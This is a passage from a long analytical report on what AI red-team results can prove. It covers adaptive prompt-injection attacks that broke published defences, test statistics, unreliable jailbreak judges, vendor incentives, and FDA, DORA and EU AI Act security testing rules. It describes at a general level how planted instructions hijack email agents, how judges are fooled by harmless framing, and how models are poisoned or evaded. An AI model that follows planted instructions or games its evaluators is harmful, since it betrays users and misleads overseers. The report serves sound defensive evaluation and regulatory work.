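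In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed messages, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the best and revised them. In the version the team used most against email and calendar agents, a language model did the revising and had up to 800 tries per scenario. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks broke most of the defences in more than 90% of scenarios. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still failed in 71% of scenarios. These rates count a scenario as broken if any of the 800 tries worked, so they can't be compared with the competitions' per-attempt rates.

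One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. The team tested it with GPT-5 Mini in three ways, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the results. A standard attack from a public test set succeeded 0% of the time. The automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, typically after 38 tries. In the human contest, which used a single scenario, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked.

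The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the success rate. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares the two runs. The automated search for attacks broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without a description of how it worked, and in 95% with the full description.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one human participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, only one beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

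Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside data. Planted text then can't change what the agent does, so the attack would have failed by design in most of the scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The study is strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise attacks. Because of the omission, it provides little evidence about limits on what the system can do, such as the fictional firm's rule that its assistant cannot open tender folders.

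### How much a clean test can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. In general, if none of n attempts succeeds, the bound is about 3 divided by n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. At 95% confidence, 300 failed attempts therefore can't rule out a system that an attacker would probably break within 100. To show with the same confidence that the chance of a break in 100 attempts is below 5%, testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

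The same arithmetic makes the fictional firm's result look worse. If each email has a 2% chance of leaking a file, 100 more emails would have about an 87% chance of leaking at least one. Because the test used only 200 emails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by learning from each failure. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a detector called Data Sentinel, their program's first proposals all failed. Midway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a successful attack. A tester who had stopped after the early rounds would have recorded zero successes and calculated a reassuring bound, but that bound would have applied only to the crude attacks that the program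 abandoned.

After the first success, an attacker can reuse what worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models. Many failed the second time, but for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a message that keeps working has better odds than 1 in 100 on later attempts.

Dependence between attempts can also make a test weaker evidence than it seems. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of 12 ideas, and all versions of an idea tend to fail together, the test is closer to 12 independent attempts. If all 12 fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 22%.

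The competition data show this clustering. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that a few scenarios were much easier than the average suggests and many were much harder. A firm whose use resembles one of the easy scenarios would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the 0.5% figure.

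In the follow-up, however, successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady rate with more attempts, as they would if the attempts were independent. The average rate can also stay steady while individuals learn, because newcomers keep arriving and skilled participants move on to harder targets. Successes against several models also jumped suddenly, which Dziemian and colleagues think may reflect someone discovering an effective method and reusing it. They found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single person.

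More attempts can therefore narrow the uncertainty about attacks like those already tried, but they provide little evidence about a method that nobody has thought of. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly separates the gaps in evidence that close with more data from those that don't.

### Who decides that an attack worked

Because there are hundreds of thousands of answers to mark, researchers usually use another AI model to mark them. Sometimes ordinary software can check the result, such as whether the agent sent money to a given account. Deciding whether a reply gives real help with a crime takes judgement, and automated judges often get it wrong.

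*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with people's majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task flagged 97.4% of the answers that people called harmful (its recall), and people called 83.5% of the answers it flagged harmful (its precision). Three general chat models had a precision of 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

The success rate a judge reports equals the true rate times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. If the true rate is 10%, the classifier reports about 11.7%, and the chat model with the lowest recall reports about 0.7%. The researchers recommend correcting success rates for the judge's precision, but that removes only the false alarms. The larger errors in their data come from missed successes, so the rates also need to be corrected for recall.

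*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked answers and found the opposite error, that standard judges greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. An attack can look effective because the judge mistakes its harmless output for harmful text. Since the error can go either way, there is no general rule for adjusting a published figure up or down, and someone has to check a sample of the answers from that test by hand.

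The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a jailbreak test on two Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Attackers can also fool the judge deliberately. In the test with 596 answers, wrapping an unchanged harmful text in harmless framing reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues met the same problem when one of their attacking programs earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times without achieving anything, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

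### Findings without a success rate

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024, but gives no overall success rate. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a common set of questions. A benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones in a particular product.

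The team records each finding much like a row in a threat model, listing the system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. The actor may be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, a case most attack research leaves out. The team starts with the impact and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team only finds problems, and the product's developers have to fix them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple attack methods often work as well as or better than mathematical ones. They also found faults outside the model. One video-processing product contained an outdated component that let a crafted file reach internal resources. Its developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A test that only sent prompts to the model would have missed this flaw.

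The evidence is anecdotal, and Microsoft chose which five cases to describe. A reader can't tell how many operations found nothing or how many findings remain unfixed. A red team can also know about a type of attack while its company's product is still vulnerable to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues explained their method with the example of a scammer who emails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises a user's mail. They published it in January 2025, the same month Aim Security found EchoLeak, a similar vulnerability, in Microsoft's own assistant.

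### Figures from late 2026, and who sells the tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for current models. In its contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts, the lowest rate of 24 models, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the highest. At a rate of 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The range is close to the 0.5% to 8.5% of the earlier follow-up, but the models, tasks and participants have all changed, so the similarity does not show that security has stayed the same.

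The tracker also tests for misuse. A single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chances are 2.9% and 6.2%. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers do not train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), published by the data company Scale on 24 November 2026, tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest rate, giving such answers to 44% of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer was under 16%, and the two lowest were under 1% (at most 18 prompts).

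The judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. But each prompt was a single message from a fixed set, so the study measured how models respond to one request, not how the two best models would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Oathout and colleagues advise testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, since attackers use it that way.

Both companies sell this work. Scale says it uses its method for AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can cite in their own safety documents. The company's *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its users and announces products that block prompt injection. Alarming results help sell such products, while a tester whose customers include the developers it ranks has a reason to judge them leniently. Neither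 interest shows that the numbers are wrong. In the earlier follow-up, Gray Swan gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, so someone other than the seller could check the numbers.

Developers' own figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat compiled the prompt-injection results that four developers had published by mid-2026 and found that they had used different tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported results from Gray Swan's benchmark and its own set of 129 browser environments, while OpenAI used an internal test of its connectors.

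### What a test report has to contain

The table lists what the report has to state for an insurer, a customer or a regulator to rely on the fictional firm's 2% figure. It also shows how the firm might fill in each item, using invented details.

| Item | The firm's email test |
|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 4.2 with the supplier's March model, link removal switched on |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Can email staff, has read the public documentation, knows that the software removes links |
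| Effort | Two testers for five days, 200 emails, no automated search |
| Success criterion | Text from the planted file reaches an address outside the firm |
| Who judged | The server log, checked by someone who wrote none of the emails |
| Baseline | With link removal off, 31 of 200 emails leak the file |
| Failures and successes | 196 and 4, with every email kept |
| Repeat after the fix | The 4 emails sent 20 times each, then two days of new attacks |

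Readers of red-team results most need to know how much effort went into the testing, and this is also the detail they are least able to guess. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a limit on the number of questions, and reach that limit before they finish. A report of no serious problems is therefore much weaker evidence after three days of testing under these conditions than after two months.

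*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cyber-attack. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 to cover every field tested. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. A dollar figure is easier to use in a threat model than a percentage, because a firm can compare it with what an attacker would gain. But the estimates depend on FAR.AI's own tools, and the headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

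Testers need a success criterion before they start, or they will be tempted to fit it to the results. Scale's graders score the request before reading the answer, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent. The same working scanner counts as a medium fault if the user asked to check their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a target.

A baseline shows what the defence contributed if the same people attack with and without it. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, success against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% of submissions to 43.7% when the organisers added a defence that marks which text to trust. Participants chose where to spend their time, so the two groups of submissions may have differed in skill and persistence, and the defence probably did not make the model weaker. The baseline should also measure performance on legitimate tasks. A buyer who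 saw only the security figures would not know that one filter in the study cut the share of these tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Retesting after a fix needs new attacks as well as the old ones. A developer can easily block four known emails, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show that this predicts little about whether a fifth will be blocked. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, which they used on Microsoft's Phi-3 models, and note that a repair can introduce a new fault.

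### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "security theatre" to the way companies and officials talk about red-teaming. The term means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper examines six exercises from the early years of chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude and the DEF CON contest, and surveys the research literature.

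Feffer and colleagues found no agreed scope, method or reporting standard for red-teaming. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour testers found. Companies usually disclosed costs when they hired crowdworkers, but not when they used experts. Some crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. The researchers conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They accept that companies may do more careful work in private, and propose a list of questions for future exercises, from who is on the team to who must fix the problems it finds.

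Practitioners reply that red-teaming is meant to find faults, not to certify that there are none. Nasr and colleagues argue that good evaluators try as hard as they can to break a defence, and that the best possible result is that they fail. FAR.AI likewise says that its highest-ranked models have no "certificate of safety". On this view, a red-team exercise that finds one serious leak was worth running, whatever its success rate.

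The reply is right about the method but doesn't answer the criticism, which is about how companies and officials use the results. Someone who reads in a product announcement that experts red-teamed a model will take it as reassurance, even if the experts would not. This can happen without bad faith. The developers of the 12 defences had tested their work and published the results, and readers had reason to believe the near-zero attack success rates until someone tried stronger attacks.

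Disclosure has improved since 2024. The follow-up competition published how many attacks were attempted, submitted and successful, along with its judging rules, its software and 95 successful attacks on an openly available model. It withheld the rest to prevent misuse. But these disclosures come from a research paper with government partners. A company that tests its own product still chooses the attackers, the time limit and the judge. If its report omits them, an outsider can't tell whether a good result reflects a secure product or a short test.

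## Medical devices and banks: regulators that already receive security tests

Some regulators can demand details that a company might leave out of a published test. In the United States, the maker of a connected medical device sends security documents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA asks for these to include the threat model and test reports. In the European Union, the most important banks must let testers attack their working systems while a financial authority follows the test. AI products already go through the American process, though neither process began with AI.

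### The law and the guidance behind an FDA submission

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, sets security duties for manufacturers of "cyber devices". *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, defines these as devices that contain software the manufacturer installed or approved, can connect to the internet, and have features an attacker could exploit. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, run processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, release patches, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

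The FDA reads "can connect to the internet" broadly. A USB port is enough, even if a technician uses it only briefly for servicing.

The FDA requests threat models and penetration tests, which Section 524B does not mention, in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dated 3 February. The guidance replaced a version from June 2025, and *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, attributes the revision partly to new quality-management rules that had just taken effect. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But a company that sends no threat model needs another way to convince the reviewer that it has looked for threats.

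### What the manufacturer sends

The threat model covers the device and everything it connects to, such as the hospital's network and the server that delivers updates. It should also cover risks from suppliers, maintenance and disposal, which an ordinary safety analysis might miss. Manufacturers can choose their method but should explain the choice.

They should also state their assumptions. The FDA's example is that hospital networks are "inherently hostile", so a manufacturer should assume that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay the data on it. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that the hospital's firewall will keep attackers out.

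A security risk management report brings together the threat model, the risk assessment, known vulnerabilities, unresolved software faults and a conclusion about residual risk. It should also make each threat traceable to the risk assessment, the software component and the test.

The FDA wants manufacturers to keep the security risk assessment separate from the safety risk assessment but link the two. Safety engineers can often estimate from past data how frequently a part will fail. The FDA considers this impossible for attacks, so it asks how easily someone could exploit each weakness. The fictional engineering firm's likelihood scale, by contrast, relied on evidence of past attacks. The FDA also expects attacks to get easier while a device is in use, so a weakness that a penetration tester could exploit before sale will probably be easier for real attackers to exploit later.

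Diagrams with explanatory text, which the FDA calls architecture views, show the trust boundaries. It recommends at least four types:

- The global system view shows the device and all its connections.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the manufacturer would prevent or respond to an attack that affects many patients at once. In the FDA's example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together, and the hospital has too few staff to watch every patient.
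- The updatability and patchability view follows an update from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment on the way that the manufacturer does not control.
- Security use case views cover the functions where a break-in could affect safety, such as delivering therapy or sounding an alarm.

If the threat model or another document already contains the information needed for these views, manufacturers can submit that document to the FDA and point to the relevant part. The reviewer can then read the engineers' own record instead of a separate compliance version.

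The software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the manufacturer's own components and the bought and open-source ones. For each component, the manufacturer should add whether anyone still maintains it and when support ends. The manufacturer should also identify every known vulnerability, explain how it was discovered and assess the risk. Hospitals should also receive the bill of materials so they can check whether a newly reported flaw affects their equipment. The FDA does not include the threat model among the documents it suggests giving to users.

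The test reports cover several kinds of work. Manufacturers show that they met each security requirement and that the defences work against the threats in the model. They also look for vulnerabilities, for example by feeding the device malformed data or searching its code for built-in passwords. Then penetration testers try to break in, and their report should state:

- how independent and how expert the testers were
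- what the test covered
- how long it lasted
- which methods the testers used
- what they found.

The manufacturer should say who did the testing and how independent they were of the developers. The FDA accepts independent testers from inside the company but thinks outsiders may sometimes be necessary. If an outside firm did the test, the manufacturer should send the firm's original report, along with its own assessment of the findings and its reasons for leaving any of them unfixed. For postponed fixes, it should give a timetable and say whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update.

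The request for the original report is probably the most useful of these recommendations, because it prevents a company from reducing forty findings to one reassuring paragraph. But the list suits ordinary software better than AI, because it omits the number of attempts the testers made.

The amount of paperwork depends on the security risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, but the same thermometer needs much more if it is connected to a network or if another machine uses its readings to adjust a treatment.

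### Attacks on the AI model

The 2026 guidance applies to devices that contain AI, but most of its advice is about software in general. The FDA's separate draft on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is dated 7 January 2025. The draft's cybersecurity section names seven risks that makers of cyber devices should address, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The table applies these risks to software that reads X-rays.

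| Risk in the draft | What could happen to the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone slips false or altered images into the training data |
| Model inversion or theft | Someone uses the software's answers to work out details of the training data or to copy the model |
| Model evasion | Someone alters an X-ray so that the software misreads it |
| Data leakage | Patients' images or other sensitive data get out |
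| Overfitting | The model has learned its training images too closely, and an attacker exploits its mistakes on other images |
| Model bias | Someone tampers with the training data so that the software does worse for one group of patients |
| Performance drift | The software gets less accurate over time, perhaps because someone has changed the data it receives |

Overfitting, bias and drift often occur without an attacker, but they are on a list of security risks because an attacker might cause or exploit them. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA makes this connection explicitly. This gives manufacturers a reason to have their security and data-science teams work on the threat model together. A security engineer may not think of a gradual loss of accuracy as an attack, and a data scientist may not suspect that anyone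 caused it.

The list has no entry for prompt injection. This hardly matters for software that only sorts X-rays, but an assistant that reads referral letters and drafts reports could follow instructions planted in a letter, much as Copilot did with an email. The FDA has begun to consider such products separately, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, covering risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

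The AI guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and the FDA's web page for it is labelled "Not for implementation". In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, and plans to draft guidance on generative AI. In the meantime, manufacturers can use an industry report, AAMI CR515:2025, which Hogan Lovells describes as detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

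The draft's status matters less than it may seem, because the guidance already in force says a manufacturer has to consider an attacker who can alter data on the hospital network, and that data includes X-rays.

### One altered X-ray, from threat model to reviewer

A fictional company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The scanner sends each X-ray to the hospital's image archive, which passes it to the software. An attacker could alter an X-ray so that the software misses a collapsed lung and leaves the patient at the bottom of the list.

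The table shows how this threat might appear in the submission. All details and numbers are invented.

| Document | Entry for the altered X-ray |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Threat 14: an attacker on the hospital network, or in control of a scanner, alters an X-ray before the software reads it |
| Multi-patient harm view | Someone who controls the link from the archive could alter every chest X-ray in the hospital |
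| Risk assessment | Easy to exploit once the attacker is on the network. Harm: delayed treatment, passed on to the safety assessment |
| Defence | The scanner adds a digital signature to each X-ray, and the software rejects any X-ray whose signature is missing or wrong |
| Test of the defence | The company's testers alter 500 signed X-rays on their way to the software, which rejects all 500 |
| Penetration test | Two outside testers work for ten days with access to a model hospital network, and report two findings |
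| First finding | A compatibility setting for older scanners makes the software accept unsigned X-rays |
| Second finding | From a scanner they control, the testers alter 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs before the scanner signs them. The software misses 62, against 9 of the same X-rays unaltered |
| Company's response | The setting is now off by default, and the manual warns about it. The second finding has no fix, but a radiologist still reads every X-ray |

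The penetration test shows that the defence does not remove the threat. A reviewer who read only the test of the defence, with its 500 rejections out of 500, might think it did. A signature proves that an X-ray came from a particular scanner and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the scanner sent a true picture. The FDA asks for this kind of proof of origin, and it is a good defence against tampering with the network. An attacker who controls the scanner gets past it, leaving only the model's own resistance to altered images.

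The reviewer can use the threat's number to trace it through the documents and question the weak points. They might ask how long a patient with a collapsed lung could wait if the software put them last, since the company's reliance on the radiologist is reasonable only if that wait is short. They might also ask who will use the compatibility setting. A hospital with older scanners will have to turn it on, and so takes on a risk that the company has decided not to remove. The FDA accepts such transfers only if the manufacturer has assessed the risk and told users about it, and it wants the manufacturer to consider whether users can manage it. A line in the manual may not be enough for a small hospital without a security team.

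The reviewer might also ask whether the testers added random specks to the 200 images or searched for changes that fool this model. The 62 misses would be more alarming if the specks were random.

### Questions, refusals and a settlement

The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete submission for review, or it can review a submission and decide against the device.

The FDA phased in its power to refuse submissions that lack the new security details. Knobbe Martens' *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance*, a law firm's note, says that until 1 October 2023 the agency would not immediately refuse such a submission and would work with the applicant to get the details. FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023) pointed out that the FDA does not carry out the acceptance check that leads to these refusals on submissions made through eSTAR, its electronic template. eSTAR became compulsory for most 510(k)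 applications, the most common type, on that same date. The refusal policy has therefore probably stopped fewer devices than its announcement suggested, and most arguments about security take place during the review itself.

In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which security could decide the outcome. A company submits alarm software for a central nursing station, and the software lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA asks for more data and, if the data are inadequate, would probably find that the software is not equivalent to the older product, because nurses depend on accurate alarms. The older product may have reached the market before anyone knew about the threat, so a new device can fail for a weakness that its predecessor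 shares.

There is less evidence about real submissions. Hogan Lovells reports a sharp rise in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices. The firm advises manufacturers on such submissions, so it is likely to notice a rise, but it also benefits when clients worry about one. The public record can't confirm or rule out the rise, because the FDA's 510(k) database lists only the devices it has cleared. Outsiders therefore can't count the submissions that failed over security or learn from them.

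A company can also face legal action after the sale. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) connects the FDA's requirements with the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the US government. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with security weaknesses and misrepresented how secure they were. Illumina did not admit liability. In a case like this, a dated threat model and an original test report can help establish what a manufacturer knew when it made its promises. That may make some manufacturers reluctant to write down their doubts.

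### Banks: attacks on live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its Articles 26 and 27 cover threat-led penetration testing, in which testers carry out a long, realistic attack based on research into who would target the firm. National authorities, or the European Central Bank for the largest banks, decide which firms must do it, based on how much each firm matters to the financial system and how exposed it is to IT risks. These firms test at least every three years, unless the authority sets a different interval.

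The method comes from TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, which the European Central Bank published in 2018 and updated in 2025 to match DORA. Under the European Commission's detailed rules of 2025, a test goes roughly like this:

1. The bank selects critical functions, such as payments, and the authority approves the scope. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the bank's defenders.
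2. An outside intelligence company studies which attackers threaten this bank and how they work. It writes a report with possible scenarios, and the control team selects at least three.
3. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan and attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them some help, such as a working login, so that the later stages of the attack also get a test.
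4. The defenders learn about the test. Both sides write reports and go through the attack together.
5. The bank gives the authority a summary of the findings, a plan for fixing the problems, and documents showing that the test followed the rules.
6. The authority issues an attestation.

The intelligence report partly serves the same purpose as a threat model. Both address Shostack's question "What can go wrong?", but the report starts with attackers and the engineers' threat model starts with the system, so each can miss threats that the other finds. Research into criminal groups may reveal that one bribes call-centre staff, which is unlikely to appear in a data-flow diagram. The diagram may reveal a forgotten connection that no known group has used yet.

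DORA is stricter than the FDA about who does the testing. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. All of them must use an external threat intelligence provider. Testers, who attack working payment systems, need proven expertise and insurance against the damage they might cause.

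A manager from the authority follows the test as it progresses and agrees to the main steps. This gives the authority better evidence of whether the testers made a serious effort than a finished report would.

The attestation confirms that the bank carried out the test according to the requirements. Its stated purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test, so that a bank operating in several countries doesn't have to repeat it. The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose testers reached the payment system in a week can receive the same attestation as one that kept them out for all 12 weeks. A customer who wants to know how well the bank did needs the summary of findings, which normally stays with the bank and the authorities.

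### Whether the bank tests cover AI

Articles 26 and 27 define the scope by what a system does for the bank, whatever technology it uses, and do not mention AI. If a bank uses a model to decide which payments to block, the model could fall within a test of the payments function. But the articles do not require testers to try poisoning the model's data or crafting payments that it will misclassify. Testers may reach the same goal by stealing an administrator's password, which is a legitimate choice in a test meant to simulate a realistic attack.

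The detailed rules allow one of the chosen scenarios to be forward-looking rather than based on current intelligence. A bank could use that scenario for an attack on its AI, though a bank with more pressing worries may reasonably use it for something else.

Live testing is also a poor fit for some AI attacks because their effects are harder to undo than those of a stolen password. Poisoning the data of a working fraud model, for example, may cause it to block real customers' payments for weeks. DORA requires banks to control the risk of damage and disruption during tests, so a careful bank would probably try such an attack on a copy of the model, outside the threat-led test. The EU's AI Act separately sets security requirements for some AI systems, including those banks use to assess people's creditworthiness.

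### Reading before sale and supervising in operation

The FDA has more power than bank regulators because it can keep a device off the market. It also sees more of the engineering. A reviewer who has the threat model, the architecture views and the original test report can notice that a threat has no test, or that a test covered a different version of the software. An improvement made during this review reaches every hospital that buys the device.

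However, the reviewer reads about the device in an environment the manufacturer has described. In the X-ray example, the compatibility setting is off by default, and the submission is accurate. But if half the customers own older scanners and turn the setting on, their devices accept unsigned images. A threat-led test of one of those hospitals might find this in an afternoon. It would also show whether the staff noticed the attack, which no document sent before the sale could show.

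The bank authority, by contrast, learns how the real system and defenders perform, but only after customers have depended on them, perhaps for years. The test also follows only a few paths through a very large organisation. Even 12 weeks of skilled work on three scenarios leaves most of the bank's systems untested, so a good result provides little evidence about an AI model that was not on any of those paths.

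Running a 12-week attack on every hospital would be unrealistic. It would be cheaper for manufacturers to keep testing devices before sale, and for a few large hospitals to include those devices in tests of their own networks and report the results back. The FDA already recommends that manufacturers keep their threat models up to date after release and repeat security tests at regular intervals, such as every year. Manufacturers would learn from the hospitals' results which of their assumptions had failed.

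Both arrangements have trouble with systems that change often. If a supplier updates a bank's model every month, a test every three years examines one version in 36. The FDA reviews changes when a manufacturer makes a new submission for a modified device, and asks for less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect security. Its 2026 guidance gives examples such as a new sterilisation method or an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged.

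That is a fair way to avoid needless paperwork for ordinary software, but it could leave a gap for AI. The X-ray company could retrain its model on new images without changing anything around it, and this would seem to fit the FDA's example. The retrained model might miss 90 of the 200 altered X-rays instead of 62. A reviewer could still raise known security concerns, but the company might not have to repeat the test that would reveal this one.

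## High-risk AI in Europe: the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282

The EU's AI Act sets security requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, whose failure could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety laws, such as the X-ray software in the previous section if it were sold in Europe. European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, on how to meet the security requirements. The requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

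### What the law asks for

Article 15(5) of the Act, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The defences have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

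- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components that go into the training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data
- model flaws.

Article 15(5) does not list prompt injection, although "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is broad enough to cover it. The article also covers a narrower range of attackers than a good threat model does. A bank employee who has permission to edit loan records and edits them dishonestly is not clearly "unauthorised" or a "third party". A developer that considered only the attackers in Article 15(5) could leave this person out.

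Developers use their technical documentation to show how they meet the requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the testing procedures, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons" (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2024). The next item is simply "cybersecurity measures put in place".

The reports have to cover the requirements for high-risk systems, so they should include security tests. On a plain reading of "all", a developer also can't file only the good results. The reports must also cover changes the developer planned in advance. For software that retrains on a schedule, this could close part of the gap in the American process, where a retrained X-ray model might not need a new security test.

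Annex IV does not require developers to report how many attacks the testers tried, what the testers knew about the defences or whether they were independent, though readers need these details to interpret a red-team result. The cybersecurity item requires developers to document their defences but not the threats those defences address. The file must also describe the developer's risk management, which may identify the threats, but a short list of defences would seem to satisfy the cybersecurity item itself.

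### Who sees the file, and for how long

The developer must complete the documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. A company that sells loan-assessment software checks its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before banks start using the product. The maker of the X-ray software would need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The notified body would read the documentation before the sale, much as the FDA's reviewers do.

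After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file. For banks' own systems, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model inside them. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the market surveillance authority. Customers receive only the instructions for use.

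Under Article 18, the developer must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the documentation cites version 12 of a threat model, the developer should therefore keep version 12 for the same period, even if its engineers now use version 30.

Smaller companies may submit simplified documentation on a form that the Commission has to design, and notified bodies must accept that form. Its design will affect how much an authority learns about the threats a small developer considered.

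### The draft, clause by clause

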